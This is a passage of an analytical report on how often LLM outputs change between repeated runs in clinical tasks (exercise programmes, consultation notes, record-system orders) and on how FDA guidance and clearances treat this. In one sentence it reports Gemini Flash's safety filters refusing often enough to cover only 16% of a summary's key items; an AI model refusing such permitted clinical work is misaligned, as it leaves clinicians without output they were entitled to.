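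Russo's any-disagreement rates are high partly because the measure rises with the number of runs. Russo ran each case 100 times, as did Shyr and colleagues, while the other studies in the table used two to five runs.

The number of runs may also help explain why OpenEvidence was perfectly consistent for Landon and colleagues but changed its antibiotic in 11 of Russo's 12 cases. If OpenEvidence had given the less common answer on 5% of runs, it would still have had a 36% chance of appearing perfectly consistent on four cases with five runs each. The tasks also differed, since a yes-or-no question leaves less room to vary than a choice of antibiotic, and the product may have changed between the studies.

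## Repeated-run results for written advice, notes and orders

An exam option or a triage level is a single item, so two runs either match or they don't. A treatment plan, clinic note or set of orders has many parts, and any of them can change or go missing, so long outputs rarely match in full. Suppose a note should contain 20 facts, and the model includes each one with 95% probability, independently of the others. The probability that two notes both include or both omit a given fact is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. The probability that they agree on all 20 is 0.905²⁰, or about 14%.

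Omissions are also harder to spot than false statements. A reviewer can check each sentence of a note against the conversation it summarises, but a missing fact leaves no sentence to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls the same weakness in LLMs that grade clinical notes "omission blindness". Orders present a different problem, because a doctor might read two orders as the same even though the record system will reject one for carrying the wrong code or going to the wrong address on the server.

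### Written advice

In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) had three models write exercise programmes for six people, including a patient with knee osteoarthritis and a risk of falling, a cancer patient and two healthy adults. Each model wrote 20 programmes per person at temperature 0, for a total of 360. Lee then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of programmes written by the same model for the same person, and counted the unique texts.

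| Model | Average similarity | Standard deviation | Unique texts out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 0.028 | 120 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 0.070 | 33 (27.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 0.071 | 84 (70%) |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini had almost the same average similarity, but Gemini's scores varied more. Although GPT-4.1 never wrote the same programme twice, its versions were all similar to one another. Gemini often returned an exact copy, which has a similarity of 1, and these copies offset a smaller number of programmes that were much less similar.

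The osteoarthritis patient shows this best, because both models averaged 0.984. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 different texts, and the similarities had a standard deviation of 0.010. Gemini wrote only two different texts, with a standard deviation of 0.048. The only split that fits these figures is 19 identical programmes and one exception. The exception appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so its similarity $s$ to the other programmes must satisfy

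$$\frac{171 \times 1 + 19s}{190} = 0.984$$

which gives $s = 0.84$. On 19 runs in 20, the patient would have received the same programme word for word. On the other run, the programme would have differed from the usual one far more than GPT-4.1's versions typically differed from each other.

Lee counts Gemini's repetition as a weakness, on the grounds that it reflects duplicated text instead of consistent reasoning and that such a model may not adapt to individual patients. But Lee gave the model the same patient each time, so identical answers are what a repeatability test should hope to find. Only a test with different patients could show a failure to adapt. The bigger concern is that the repetition itself was unstable. When Lee reran the osteoarthritis case, Gemini wrote 11 unique texts instead of two, so a hospital that relied on the first test would have expected a much steadier tool.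 (Some of the textual differences may come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Lee used to strip each output down to the prescription before comparing them.)

The similarity scores also gave little sign of changes in the exercise itself. Lee had Claude classify the intensity of the first four weeks of each programme. GPT-4.1, which Lee considered the most suitable model for clinical use, produced 20 programmes for each of the four people with medical conditions. Claude classified the aerobic exercise as low intensity in 67 of these programmes and moderate in 12, and could not classify one. Since 12 is fewer than the 20 programmes each person had, at least one person must have received low-intensity exercise on some runs and moderate on others.

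For another of these patients, Gemini's 20 programmes had an average similarity of 0.946, but 17 of them did not state the intensity of the resistance exercises clearly enough to classify. Gemini also had the highest average score, 3.99 out of 4, on a checklist of whether each programme mentioned contraindications, precautions, monitoring and warnings, so including the expected safety language does not ensure that a programme tells the patient how hard to work.

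### Clinical notes

Many hospitals are interested in tools that turn a recorded consultation into a note. Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, tested 12 models on 112 transcripts of role-played consultations, with ten runs per transcript at temperature 0. They used three measures:

- consistency rate, the share of pairs of notes that were identical as text
- semantic consistency, the similarity in meaning between pairs of notes
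- semantic similarity, the similarity in meaning between each note and one written by an expert.

The two semantic measures use BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarity scores. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median consistency rate of 0%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two smallest Llama models had 100%. But semantic consistency was above 96 out of 100 for every model, and Carandang and colleagues concluded that all 12 were stable. They judged Llama 3.1-70B the most reliable because it combined a semantic consistency of 100 with notes close to the experts' versions.

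Llama 3.1-70B's semantic consistency score of 100 probably doesn't reflect some variation between its notes. Its median consistency rate was 80%. Ten notes make 45 pairs, and 36 of them (80%) are identical only if nine notes match and one differs. A semantic consistency of exactly 100 on such transcripts makes sense only if the study took the median over the pairs. With 36 identical pairs, that median is 100 whatever the tenth note contains, and in a hospital that note would be in a patient's record.

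Models that produced the same text on every run did not necessarily write notes closer to the experts' notes. Llama 3.2-1B, one of the models with a 100% consistency rate, had the lowest similarity to the expert notes, at 80.5, while GPT-4o-mini, which almost never produced the same text twice, had the highest, at 87.3.

BERTScore can also miss the differences that matter most in a note. If one version of a 400-word note leaves out "allergic to penicillin", nearly every other token still matches perfectly, so the score hardly changes. To find such differences, someone has to list the facts and check each version for them.

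In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes for each of 14 simulated consultations, and two raters compared the notes with a checklist of the facts they should contain. On average, 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes, nearly 30% in only one or two, and the rest in none. Omissions made up 86% of the errors. One omission, in a pneumonia case, was the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital.

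These figures imply that a single note would have been correct on 63% to 73% of the facts. Grading one note per case would have measured that accuracy well enough, but would not have shown that the next version would include many of the missing facts and omit others that had been present. The model is now old, and the study had a design flaw. Kernberg and colleagues requested all three notes in the same chat, so the second and third requests included the earlier notes, which could have made the notes more or less alike.

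*Stochastic Incompleteness* (2026) found the same problem in newer models, though it tested only one case, a heart attack caused by a blocked coronary artery. Each of eight models completed 50 runs of a 30-step conversation about the patient, and each run ended with a summary that should have included 16 key items. Llama 4 Scout mentioned which artery was blocked in only 22% of its summaries, even though it identified the artery correctly when asked directly. At that rate, someone who read three summaries would have a 47% chance of never seeing the artery named.

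The 100 summaries from Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick contained no false statements, so a check for invented facts would have passed every one. Five of the other models included 83% to 95% of the key items, which suggests that the omissions were avoidable. The eighth model, Gemini Flash, gave very consistent responses but included only 16% of the items because its safety filters often made it refuse.

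### Orders in the patient record

When an agent that places orders omits one, a test or referral may never happen, whereas an omission in a note leaves a clinician with less information. MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests such agents on 300 tasks in a simulated record system. The agent sends requests to read or write to the record, and the benchmark scores one attempt per task as pass or fail.

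Bellibatlu and colleagues reran part of the benchmark to test whether an agent places the same orders each time. Five of the benchmark's ten task types can involve writing to the record. Recording a measurement and requesting a referral always do, while the other three depend on the patient's results, such as ordering magnesium only if the last level was recent and low. The researchers ran the first ten tasks of each of these five types five times on each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. Both models were quantised to four bits, a form of compression that lets them run on a single consumer GPU.

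The study then needed a rule for when two orders are the same. Its broadest measure compares the full content of every order and the server address to which the agent sent it. A run with no order counts as different from a run with one. Three narrower measures show what kind of difference occurred:

- whether the agent placed an order on some runs but not on others
- whether it sent orders to different addresses
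- whether the clinical content changed, meaning the code for the test or procedure, the recorded value, the drug, or its dose, rate or route.

The measure of clinical content ignores timestamps and the readable label beside each code, so "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" count as the same order if their codes match. If the measure had included labels, Llama at temperature 0.05 would have shown changes in clinical content on ten tasks instead of none.

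The rates cover only "ordering groups", the tasks on which the agent placed an order in at least one of the five runs, because orders cannot vary on a task where the agent never places one.

| | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering groups | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Any difference in orders | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order on some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
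| Different server address | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Change between pass and fail | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

At temperature 0.7, Llama's orders differed across the five runs in all 43 ordering groups. In 26 groups, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. Some of this inconsistency may come from unnecessary orders rather than omissions, because in three of the task types the right action can be to order nothing. The agent gave little warning, and in 61 of the 72 runs without an order it only declared the task finished.

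The clinical content changed in 28 groups, most often in the code or the recorded value. The drug changed in five groups and the dose in three. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. Another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and a third entered 77 under that code. In another task, one run requested a gram of magnesium, while another recorded a measurement and requested no drug.

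Sending a request to a different server address can matter as much as changing its content. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to the two addresses the agents had used. The server created the referral at one address and rejected it at the other. The agents could not detect this, because MedAgentBench reports success for any write request in a readable format without carrying it out.

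In 22 of Llama's 43 groups, the orders differed but the benchmark failed all five runs. It recorded these agents as consistent although they had failed in different ways. No task passed all five runs with orders that differed in clinical content, so the study shows this inconsistency only among failures.

The rates themselves should not be applied to other systems. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at temperature 0.7, and a model that fails this often can fail in many ways. The agents also had to write their own server requests, which caused many of the misdirected orders. A second version of MedAgentBench gives the agent ready-made tools instead, and GPT-4.1 reached 91% success on it. Higher success does not guarantee stable orders, but it leaves less room for this kind of mistake.

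Compression explains only part of the variation. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen at temperature 0.7 with eight-bit compression, which preserves more of the original model, results for the same ten tasks still varied. The address problems disappeared, but all ten tasks now had an order on some runs and none on others.

Temperature matters even more. The batching tests showed that this system repeats its text exactly under greedy decoding when it handles one request at a time, so the same experiment at temperature 0 would have produced no variation.

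Comparing requests still does not show what ends up in the record. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 cases in which the server saved an order but the confirmation never reached the agent. An agent built on Qwen3-8B created five duplicate records without a retry rule and 51 with an ordinary rule to retry after an error. Every retry repeated an order that was correct the first time, so a comparison that treats orders as a set, ignoring repeats, would miss the duplicates.

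### Newer models and what a pass-or-fail score hides

For frontier models, the nearest comparable evidence is about whether they complete a task on every run, not whether their orders match. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks adapted from family doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Its system, unlike MedAgentBench's, carries out the agent's orders and then checks the record. Each model ran each task three times at its default temperature.

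GPT-5.5, the best of the 12, succeeded on 46.3% of runs but on all three runs for only 28% of tasks, which is its pass^3. Claude Opus 4.6 was second, with 31.7% and 18%. The published scores also allow an estimate of how often the outcome changed. GPT-5.5's pass@3 was 57.4%, which cannot be a simple count of tasks because 100 tasks would give a whole number. It does fit the average over tasks of

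$$1-\left(1-\frac{c}{3}\right)^3$$

where $c$ is the number of successful runs on a task. Together, the three scores imply that GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three runs for 28 tasks, on two runs for 21, on one for 13 and on none for 38. The outcome therefore changed between runs on 34 tasks, and two runs of the same task disagreed about 23% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 29 tasks and 19%.

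Both models have newer successors. A task's outcome can change between runs even when the orders do not, because the agent must meet every checkpoint to pass, and tasks average nearly seven. For example, a run with perfect orders can fail because its note omits a monitoring plan. An LLM also grades some checkpoints, and its grading may be inconsistent.

When these two models failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never placed the order. Two runs could therefore both recommend a scan in their notes when only one had ordered it. Anyone testing a tool that writes notes and places orders has to compare the notes and the orders separately across runs.

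Outside medicine, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the actions models took across repeated runs. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each carried out 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. The sequences of tools they used were 87% similar on average, but the details they entered into those tools, such as dates and search terms, were only 69% consistent. Fewer than 5% of the final messages were identical.

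Changes in those details did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. This may not hold in medicine. Rewording a search usually does no harm, but changing the corresponding detail of a prescription means changing the drug or the dose. The grading was also lenient about such details, because it checked only whether key entries matched an expected pattern.

Other errors stay the same on every run. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five recent systems audit 148 patient records three times each, answering questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. The possible verdicts were yes, no and two kinds of "cannot tell". The systems gave the same verdict on all three runs for 69% to 80% of cases, but for 14% to 21% of cases that repeated verdict was wrong.

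In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, 48% to 64% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the system, came from cases with the same wrong answer in all three runs. The rest came from cases where the runs disagreed, so repetition would have given some warning. These figures support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that the systems are "mostly *stably* wrong" and that asking again will not expose the error.

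Pass-or-fail results don't show what the agent did, even when the test is repeated. A run can fail because the agent omitted a referral, placed an order that the server rejected or requested the wrong drug. One type of check in PhysicianBench accepts a high-intensity statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at any dose within the correct range, so two successful runs might prescribe different doses. These differences affect which safeguards a hospital needs. An automatic check that every recommended action has a matching order could catch a missing referral, but not a wrong dose that appears in both the note and the order.

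## What the FDA asks for and what it has reviewed

No general rule in the United States requires a check of how often a generative AI tool's output changes between runs, so a hospital that buys one to write notes or place orders can't assume that a regulator has checked. The FDA recommends this check, with qualifications, in a 2025 draft guidance, and describes a fuller version in a 2026 discussion paper that is neither guidance nor policy. The public file for the first cleared product whose maker says it uses patient-facing language models contains no repeated-run results. Many decision support tools never go through FDA review.

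### Tools the agency does not review

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. According to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for an advisory committee, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless it falls under one of the exclusions in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added an exclusion for some clinical decision support in 2016. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

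- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline
- it gives its recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient
- the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance, updated in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers, among other things, whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can review the reasons for a recommendation. Neither factor depends on how often the recommendation would change if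 someone entered the same case again.

If the triage tool for the man with the weak hand reads only a nurse's notes and gives its reasons, its maker could argue for this exclusion. The same tool could not qualify if it were offered to patients at home, even though its answers would vary just as much. The nurse can check the tool's reasons against the man's history and a stroke guideline, but she may not catch the error if the advice to see the family doctor includes a plausible argument for a trapped nerve.

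Among products that count as devices, the FDA focuses on software that could endanger patients if it malfunctioned. The boundary is still unclear for generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency acknowledges a growing range of generative tools in health care, and that some or all of them may be outside the focus of its oversight, but that it does not identify which. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the FDA has reviewed anything about a tool just because it is on the market.

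### What binds a manufacturer

Most software devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Manufacturers must also validate their designs, manage risks, and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These duties could lead a careful manufacturer to run the same input repeatedly and compare the outputs, because advice that changes at random is a hazard. However, they do not prescribe this test, the number of runs or an acceptable rate of disagreement.

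The FDA could make such a test binding for one type of device through special controls, which are requirements for a category of moderate-risk devices. The agency explains in its draft guidance for makers of AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that it may use a De Novo decision to make a performance monitoring plan a special control. It could do the same with repeated-run testing when it authorises, for example, the first triage chatbot. Every later chatbot in that category would then need the test.

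### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's draft guidance covers AI devices in general, including those that read scans or heart tracings. It is labeled "Draft – Not for Implementation", and the FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means that something is recommended but not required.

The FDA's most direct request is in a list of study results for the maker to submit, which includes an evaluation of repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". The maker can use phantom, simulated, contrived or clinical data, so written test cases would be acceptable in principle. Elsewhere, the FDA writes that even if no rule or guidance for a device type specifies such studies, they can help reviewers quantify the uncertainty of the device's outputs "when provided", which leaves the maker to decide whether to provide them.

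The FDA also suggests validation methods for several kinds of device. Devices that estimate a defined measurement, for which an accepted reference method exists, "may need a precision study". For decision support that predicts patient outcomes, the FDA suggests long-term follow-up data and tests of whether the predicted risks match what happened. For devices that resemble questionnaires, it suggests evidence that they measure the intended property, but does not mention the test-retest studies that usually accompany such evidence. An LLM tool that suggests a diagnosis or the next test does not clearly belong to any of these groups, so its maker could claim to have followed the advice without submitting results from repeated runs.

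An appendix explains why some diagnostic devices don't need a precision study. Repeated use might harm the patient, as with a device that uses radiation. Or the device might monitor something that keeps changing, such as blood flow, so nobody can measure the same true value twice. These reasons don't apply to a tool that reads a written note.

Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The FDA notes that a precision study does not measure the clinical reference standard, so nobody has to establish which patients have the disease. It recommends reducing variation as a potentially low-cost way to improve a product before the main clinical study. The maker of a text-based tool therefore has little reason to skip the test based on the phrase "when feasible." The word "appropriate" leaves more room, because the FDA does not define when a precision study is appropriate for advice in prose.

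Other parts of the draft would help someone interpret repeated runs. The FDA wants study protocols to describe how the maker will record which version or state of the device was used for each patient. It also asks makers to explain any difference between the tested and released versions. When the test data include several observations per patient, the analysis should account for the correlation between them, so a maker could not present repeated runs of one case as separate patients.

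For robustness, the FDA asks makers to assess reasonably foreseeable changes in the input and conditions of use, as appropriate to the risk. Reordering a medication list would seem to count as such a change. Where applicable, the draft also asks makers to assess how much the experts who set the reference answers differ from one another and how much each expert's own judgements vary. With those figures, a maker could compare its tool's consistency with that of individual doctors, which few of the published studies have done.

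### Why standard deviations do not settle the matter for text

The two main statistics in the appendix are the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation. The FDA recommends calculating them from a continuous quantity, such as a probability score. This works for a tool that reports a percentage risk of stroke, but even then the tool's advice can change without these statistics showing it.

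Suppose a tool recommends emergency care when its risk score is at least 50, and one patient's score averages 51 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 31% of runs fall below 50 and two runs give opposite advice 43% of the time, even though the coefficient of variation is only 4%. A patient whose score averages 60 with the same standard deviation would almost never receive different advice, so the tester has to know how close each patient is to the threshold.

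The coefficient of variation is not meaningful when the output is a category, because it depends on how the categories are coded. If a tool recommends emergency care on 97 runs out of 100 and the family doctor on three, a tester might code emergency care as 1 and the family doctor as 0. The mean is then 0.97, the standard deviation is 0.17 and the coefficient of variation is 18%. With the codes reversed, the mean is 0.03 and the coefficient is 569%. The standard deviation is the same either way, and twice its square gives the pairwise disagreement, about 6%. This works only for two categories, because with three or more unordered categories, such as possible diagnoses, the standard deviation also depends on an arbitrary numbering.

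A maker could also follow the FDA's example of a probability score and miss variation in the advice that the nurse reads, which is the relevant output. If a model assigns "emergency" a probability of 0.8 on every run, that score has a standard deviation of zero. But the software still draws the word at random, so 32% of pairs of runs would disagree about where to send the patient.

The FDA writes that validation should address every type of output, including categories. But in its advice on precision, it names no statistic for categories or prose, and it proposes no acceptable limit for the statistics it does name. The maker of an LLM tool would have to decide for itself what counts as a matching answer.

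The FDA has considered how to make test results public. Its outline for a model card, a short description of a device for users, includes "precision (reproducibility)" among the performance figures, but model cards are optional. The FDA's completed example, for an invented heart-screening tool, reports sensitivity, specificity and two predictive values but no precision figure.

In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, FDA's device centre put the final version of the guidance on its B-list, which is for documents it plans to publish if resources allow. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. Covington's August alert on the agency's approach to AI does not mention a final version. Even the final version would be advisory.

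### What the advisory committee recommended

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee took a firmer position on generative AI in November 2024, recommending that evaluation before marketing characterise a device's repeatability and reproducibility, along with its uncertainty, hallucination rates and the severity of its errors (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2024). The committee did not limit this to devices that estimate measurements, though it wanted the amount of evidence to match the risk. The committee only advises the FDA, so its recommendation does not bind manufacturers.

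The committee justified treating these products differently by describing them as probabilistic and earlier devices as largely deterministic. It also said that users may need to know that outputs might not be reproducible. A general warning would not help the nurse much, because it would be the same whether the tool changed its advice on one run in 1,000 or one run in three. She would need to know the rate, preferably for patients like the one in front of her.

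Committee members thought some of this evidence might be hard to provide when a device uses another company's model. They suggested that the maker should then supply what it can about the model's training data. Evidence of repeatability is much easier to provide, because a maker can enter the same cases into its finished product many times without knowing anything about the model inside, as Atil and colleagues did with hosted models. Relying on a supplier does make it harder to explain variation in the output or to keep that variation from changing.

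### Repeated runs in the 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA's device centre released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments on how the agency might evaluate these products. According to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is looking for a new approach because testing has traditionally covered a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and generative devices may accept and produce too many for this to be practical.

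The proposed alternative resembles how doctors are assessed, since they qualify without being tested on every possible patient. An FDA press release describes two stages before a device is marketed. Benchmarking tests the device outside clinical care, and clinical confirmation then examines whether it performs as intended.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists ten elements of benchmarking in its account, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). They include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose and calculating doses. Element R.1, "Robustness, reliability, reproducibility", covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. The table shows each test applied to the man with the weak hand.

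| Test | What the tester changes | Example | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Enter the original note several times | Repeatability |
| Paraphrases | The wording | Write "left-hand weakness" for "weakness in his left hand" | Robustness |
| Input order | The sequence of facts | List his medicines before his symptoms | Robustness |
| Long conversations | The messages before the question | Report the weakness after 30 messages about diet | Robustness, if those messages should not affect the advice |

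This goes further than the draft guidance because it names repeated runs and applies to devices that produce text. But R.1 combines four tests, so if a maker reports a single score for it, good results on paraphrases of easy cases could hide disagreement between identical runs of hard cases. A tester also needs the repeated runs to interpret the other three tests, since an answer may change by chance alone.

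According to Innolitics, the results would be more credible if the maker tested the final product as users receive it, not the underlying model alone. For an LLM tool, that includes its document search, hidden instructions and sampling settings. The maker would also fix its methods and acceptance criteria in advance and have independent experts judge the answers. If an LLM acts as the judge, the FDA would require it to be independent too, and the maker would need to test its repeatability.

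How much testing a device needs would depend on how directly it guides or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Innolitics places advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on this scale and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain high. The weak-hand tool would probably rank high too, because it directs the patient to a particular place and a missed warning of stroke could leave him disabled. A version for patients might rank higher still, because patients are less able to check the advice.

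The FDA would count both missed and unnecessary emergency referrals as harmful. A maker could make its tool perfectly consistent by having it send everyone to the emergency department, so repeatability results need to appear beside the rates of both errors.

The paper gives developers little help in deciding how much variation is acceptable. Covington notes that the FDA does not match regions of its risk grid to particular levels of testing. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes the more basic criticism that the agency acknowledges these devices produce varied outputs but does not discuss how to write the design requirements from which acceptance criteria should follow. To specify in advance what result would count as a failure, a developer must first decide which variations its users can tolerate.

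Innolitics also reports that the FDA is considering comparing open-ended answers with a clinician standard, either an expert panel's consensus or a median clinician's performance. Unless the clinicians judge some cases twice, a manufacturer could compare its device with them on accuracy but not on repeatability.

The FDA says the paper is not draft or final guidance, does not propose policy changes and does not communicate what evidence the agency expects in future submissions. The paper also does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority to adopt these approaches. Element R.1 is therefore a topic for comment, and manufacturers are not required to follow it.

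The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026, but formal policy could take much longer. According to Covington, the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, it made some policy through individual decisions. Manufacturers may therefore learn more about current expectations from the public record of what the FDA has cleared than from the discussion paper.

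### Testing before or after release

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before marketing if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics favours this approach, arguing that a study before release covers one version in one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is less confident that the FDA would follow through, because it has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to accept them.

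Innolitics' argument is persuasive for problems that depend on real patients, such as unfamiliar accents or unusual combinations of illness, but much weaker for repeatability. Before release, a maker can measure how often repeated runs on the same written case disagree, without recruiting patients or waiting for outcomes. After release, the tool will usually run once for each patient, so nobody sees the other answers it might have given. The FDA suggests periodic clinician review of real outputs as one form of monitoring, but reviewers would see only these single answers. They might find an error without learning whether it occurs on every run or one in 20.

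Two other approaches in the discussion paper could reveal such variation if the maker ran each case several times. One is periodic re-benchmarking. The other is shadow deployment, in which the tool processes real cases but staff do not see its output, so the extra runs would not affect anyone's care.

### When the supplier changes the model

Results from before release also lose their value if the supplier later changes the model. According to Covington, the FDA's discussion paper includes a question on how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates by an outside supplier, possibly through contracts and technical controls. Arnold & Porter adds that the agency is considering a range of responses to changes, from recording them in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation first.

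Manufacturers can already use a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests that each must pass. They include the plan in the original submission, and if the FDA authorises it, they can make those changes later without a new submission. The plan works well for planned updates, but a supplier's unannounced updates are harder to cover because the manufacturer cannot test a change before release if it does not know about it.

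In an October 2024 submission to the FDA, Innolitics suggested catching such changes by running the same performance test every night and looking for differences. This would work only if the manufacturer already knew how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose the test has 200 cases, and two runs of an unchanged tool disagree on 10% of them. Any two nights will then differ on about 20 cases, usually between 12 and 28. An alarm set at five changed answers would go off almost every night. An alarm based on total accuracy could miss a real update because new errors can cancel out corrections, as D'Amario and colleagues' test on two computers suggests.

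The manufacturer can make the comparison more sensitive by running each case several times a night and tracking how often each answer appears. If a tool has for months recommended emergency care for one patient on about 80% of runs, and the figure drops to 40%, something has probably changed. This takes more computing but no extra clinical judgement, because the cases and the method of classifying the answers stay the same.

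The FDA has also proposed a voluntary file through which model developers could give it confidential information. Device makers could refer to the file, with permission, in their own submissions. Innolitics lists possible contents, including a model's training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. Details of batching, seeds and how long pinned versions will remain available would also help reviewers judge whether repeated-run results will continue to hold. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A device maker may have more success if its contract requires the supplier to give notice of changes.

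### What the UpDoc file shows

The FDA cleared UpDoc's diabetes product on 23 December 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), UpDoc describes the product as the first software of its kind to use patient-facing LLMs. UpDoc's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice, chat or keypad, and receive instructions about their next dose.

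The public documents describe a "Conversation Service" that talks to patients and a separate "Clinical Service", with the software calculating doses from rules that the patient's clinician has set. They never mention a language model, but Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* says that one handles the conversation while a locked, deterministic algorithm determines the dose.

This design removes much of the repeatability problem. Given the same glucose readings, symptoms and treatment plan, the algorithm should calculate the same dose every time, whereas an LLM that chose the dose itself might not. The company also limits dose changes to 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise.

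The conversation could still introduce variation if the language model interprets what patients say. Under UpDoc's rules, a symptom that is not in the treatment plan locks the system and triggers an instruction to seek medical attention. Suppose a patient says, "I felt a bit strange after lunch," and the software records a symptom on nine runs in ten. The app would tell the patient to seek help on those nine runs and might calculate an insulin dose on the tenth. The algorithm would have applied its rules correctly each time, but to different data. A screen asking the patient to confirm each entry would reduce this risk. It is unclear from the public documents whether the product has such a screen or how it converts speech into data.

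A repeatability test of the whole product would therefore need to cover the conversation as well as the dosing algorithm, from the patient's words to the final instruction. The tester could feed the same recordings and messages into the app many times and compare both the data it records and the instructions it gives.

The public file contains no report of such a test. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". UpDoc confirms in its summary that it performed no clinical testing. The FDA division that conducted the review also handles chemistry tests, whose makers routinely submit precision studies.

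Despite the "Not applicable" entry, the FDA describes comprehensive software and usability testing across expected uses under a different heading, and finds the documentation acceptable. Those tests may have included repeated conversations, with results that the company gave to the FDA but neither published. The company may also have run repeated conversations without submitting the results, or never run them. The public file does not show which of these happened, so readers can conclude only that repeated-run results were not disclosed.

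The absence is less surprising because UpDoc had to show substantial equivalence to d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator that patients operate by keypad. The products share a purpose and a general method of calculating doses, and the company identified voice and chat as differences. A review based on that comparison emphasizes the dosing rules, although random variation is more likely to arise in the conversation.

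### Future changes to UpDoc

The FDA also authorised a change control plan for the product. Its decision summary lists planned changes to default settings, insulin references, dosing features, the interface and data entry methods. Any change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass every automated test. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly.

These are strict standards, but the summary does not specify how many times the company must run each test, and a rule that every test must pass is stricter when the tests are repeated more often. Running each test once may be enough for conventional software. But if an LLM misreads one test message on one run in 20, a single round of testing would miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten rounds would still miss it about 60% of the time.

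None of the listed categories explicitly covers replacing the language model. According to UpDoc's summary, the company will evaluate whether any change outside the plan needs a new submission. The FDA requires one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company could repeat its conversation tests and decide whether a submission is needed before releasing a planned replacement, but if a supplier changed the model without announcing it, the company would first have to detect the change.

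The product is a limited precedent for tools that write diagnoses, choose treatments or place orders, because the FDA cleared a system that uses fixed rules to make the decision about insulin. Based on the public evidence, the FDA did not accept an LLM's free-text recommendation as repeatable enough for medical use.

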